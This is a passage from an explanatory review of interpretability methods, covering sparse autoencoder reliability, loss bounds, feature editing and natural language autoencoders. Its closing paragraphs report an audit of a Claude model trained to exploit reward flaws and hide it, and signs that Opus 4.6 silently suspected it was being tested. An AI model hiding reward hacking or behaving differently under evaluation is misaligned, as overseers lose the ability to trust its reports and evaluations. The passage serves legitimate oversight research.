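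The cause is a single direction in the model's activations with extremely large values. It can account for 99.9% of the variation, and an SAE can rebuild it from many different combinations of features. A researcher who described only the most important features would therefore mostly describe how one run rebuilds that direction.

The same direction inflates reconstruction scores. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33% of the variation outside that direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

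Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, certify a different property, which is whether an SAE preserves enough of a model's predictions. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, using only features that appeared in an earlier sample of text. The original model's expected loss R(M), a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, then satisfies

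R(M) ≤ R(SAE version) + ε + Δ × η

Here ε is the average change in loss due to reconstruction, η is the share of new inputs that need a feature missing from the earlier sample, and Δ is the largest possible change in loss. Suppose the SAE version has a loss of 5 bits per token, ε is 0.5, η is 0.02 and Δ is 19. The limit is then 5 + 0.5 + (0.02 × 19) = 5.88 bits per token, plus a margin for estimating these quantities from a finite sample.

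Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained limits on loss for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B that are lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens (about 15.6 bits for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens). An SAE could meet this standard and still make the model's predictions much worse. The limits also apply to the whole reconstruction and don't show whether any single feature has a readable meaning.

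### When a feature is active and what it does

A description can be right about when a feature is active without showing what the model uses it for, as with the motif features of ESM-2. Detection, fuzzing and simulation can't show what the feature is used for either, however hard the negative examples are.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves that observations of natural text are generally not enough to determine how raising a feature affects a model's output. For example, suppose one model outputs h₁ and another outputs h₁ + 5h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are internal activations and h₂ is zero on all natural text. The two models are indistinguishable on natural text, but if a feature's direction points partly along h₂, raising the feature has a larger effect in the second model.

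Researchers who have a model's weights can use its gradients to predict whether removing a feature will raise or lower the output. Across four pairs of models and sparse autoencoders, these predictions were correct in 91 to 97% of cases, while predictions from a linear fit between the feature's activation and the output were correct in only 17 to 35%. The linear fit did worse than chance, probably in part because it used only the last token and so predicted no change for features that were active elsewhere.

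In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature most strongly associated with such answers barely changed that probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

Even editing a feature can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that the model did not normally use. In other cases, removing a feature may have no effect because another part of the model does the same job. The edit also needs to leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place:

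h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here D is the matrix of decoder directions, and z and z′ are the feature activations before and after the edit. Using the reconstruction D z′ instead would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error.

### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders describe a whole activation vector in a few short paragraphs, without using a dictionary of features, and then try to rebuild the vector from the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained them for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

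The method uses two modified copies of the model. The verbalizer receives the activation vector in a fixed prompt, where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description and estimates the original vector. It learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

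FVE = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers prevented this by first training the verbalizer on another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text, and then penalising changes in its writing. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so the two copies were probably not relying on a hidden code.

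The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text didn't mention. False claims were about equally common throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

The researchers also tested some descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the description mentioned rabbits and carrots. They changed these to mice and cheese, reconstructed vectors from the old and new descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

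### Whether reconstruction shows that a description is true

In *natural language autoencoders*, its announcement of the method, Anthropic treats a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an accurate reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that the text correctly states what the activation does.

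They give the example of a description that mentions words like "sorry" and then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be all that the reconstructor needs. With invented scores, three versions might compare as follows:

| Description | FVE | Predicted effect of removing the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" | 0.70 | None stated |
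| The same, and the model is softening bad news | 0.70 | Blunter bad news |
| The same, and the model is estimating the reader's social class | 0.70 | Less adjustment to the reader's class |

Removing the activation could show which prediction is right, but the reconstruction score can't. Adding a claim about the model's purpose may change the score in practice, but Šekrst and Geld argue that the score depends on whether the wording moves the reconstructed vector closer to the original, not on whether the claim is true.

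Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the truth of a description's claims matters. Deleting a single true claim from a description damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But among the false claims, deleting one related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this pattern if the score depends on closeness in meaning. All of the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing with it.

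One possible reply is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they check by other methods, and never treat reconstruction as proof. For example, the descriptions suggested that an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian because it had inferred that the user spoke Russian. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found foreign prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. Šekrst and Geld accept that such checks are sound, so their objection applies more to the score than to how the researchers use it.

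Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made edits that changed a stated reason rather than a topic. In one test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's activation, which made odd answers much more common. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the activation affects the choice, but does not show whether the activation is a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. They add that the evidence came from changing the model's activations, not from the reconstruction score.

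The strongest reply may come from an audit with a known answer. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, AI agents that could use a natural language autoencoder found this cause, while agents with SAEs did not reliably find it. Correctly describing a hidden motive takes more than identifying an activation. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, which had learned about these flaws in training, so some of the answer may have come from that training rather than from the activation.

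The objection matters most when nobody knows the correct answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of the transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, the model never mentioned the suspicion in its output. The signs generally became less common when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld note that an activation representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

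One proposed test uses the autoencoder's own parts. A researcher would edit the description's claim about the model's belief, then reconstruct the activation from both the original and edited descriptions. If replacing "suspects a test" with "notices exam-style formatting" leaves the reconstruction unchanged, its score gives no reason to prefer either claim. If the reconstruction changes, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.
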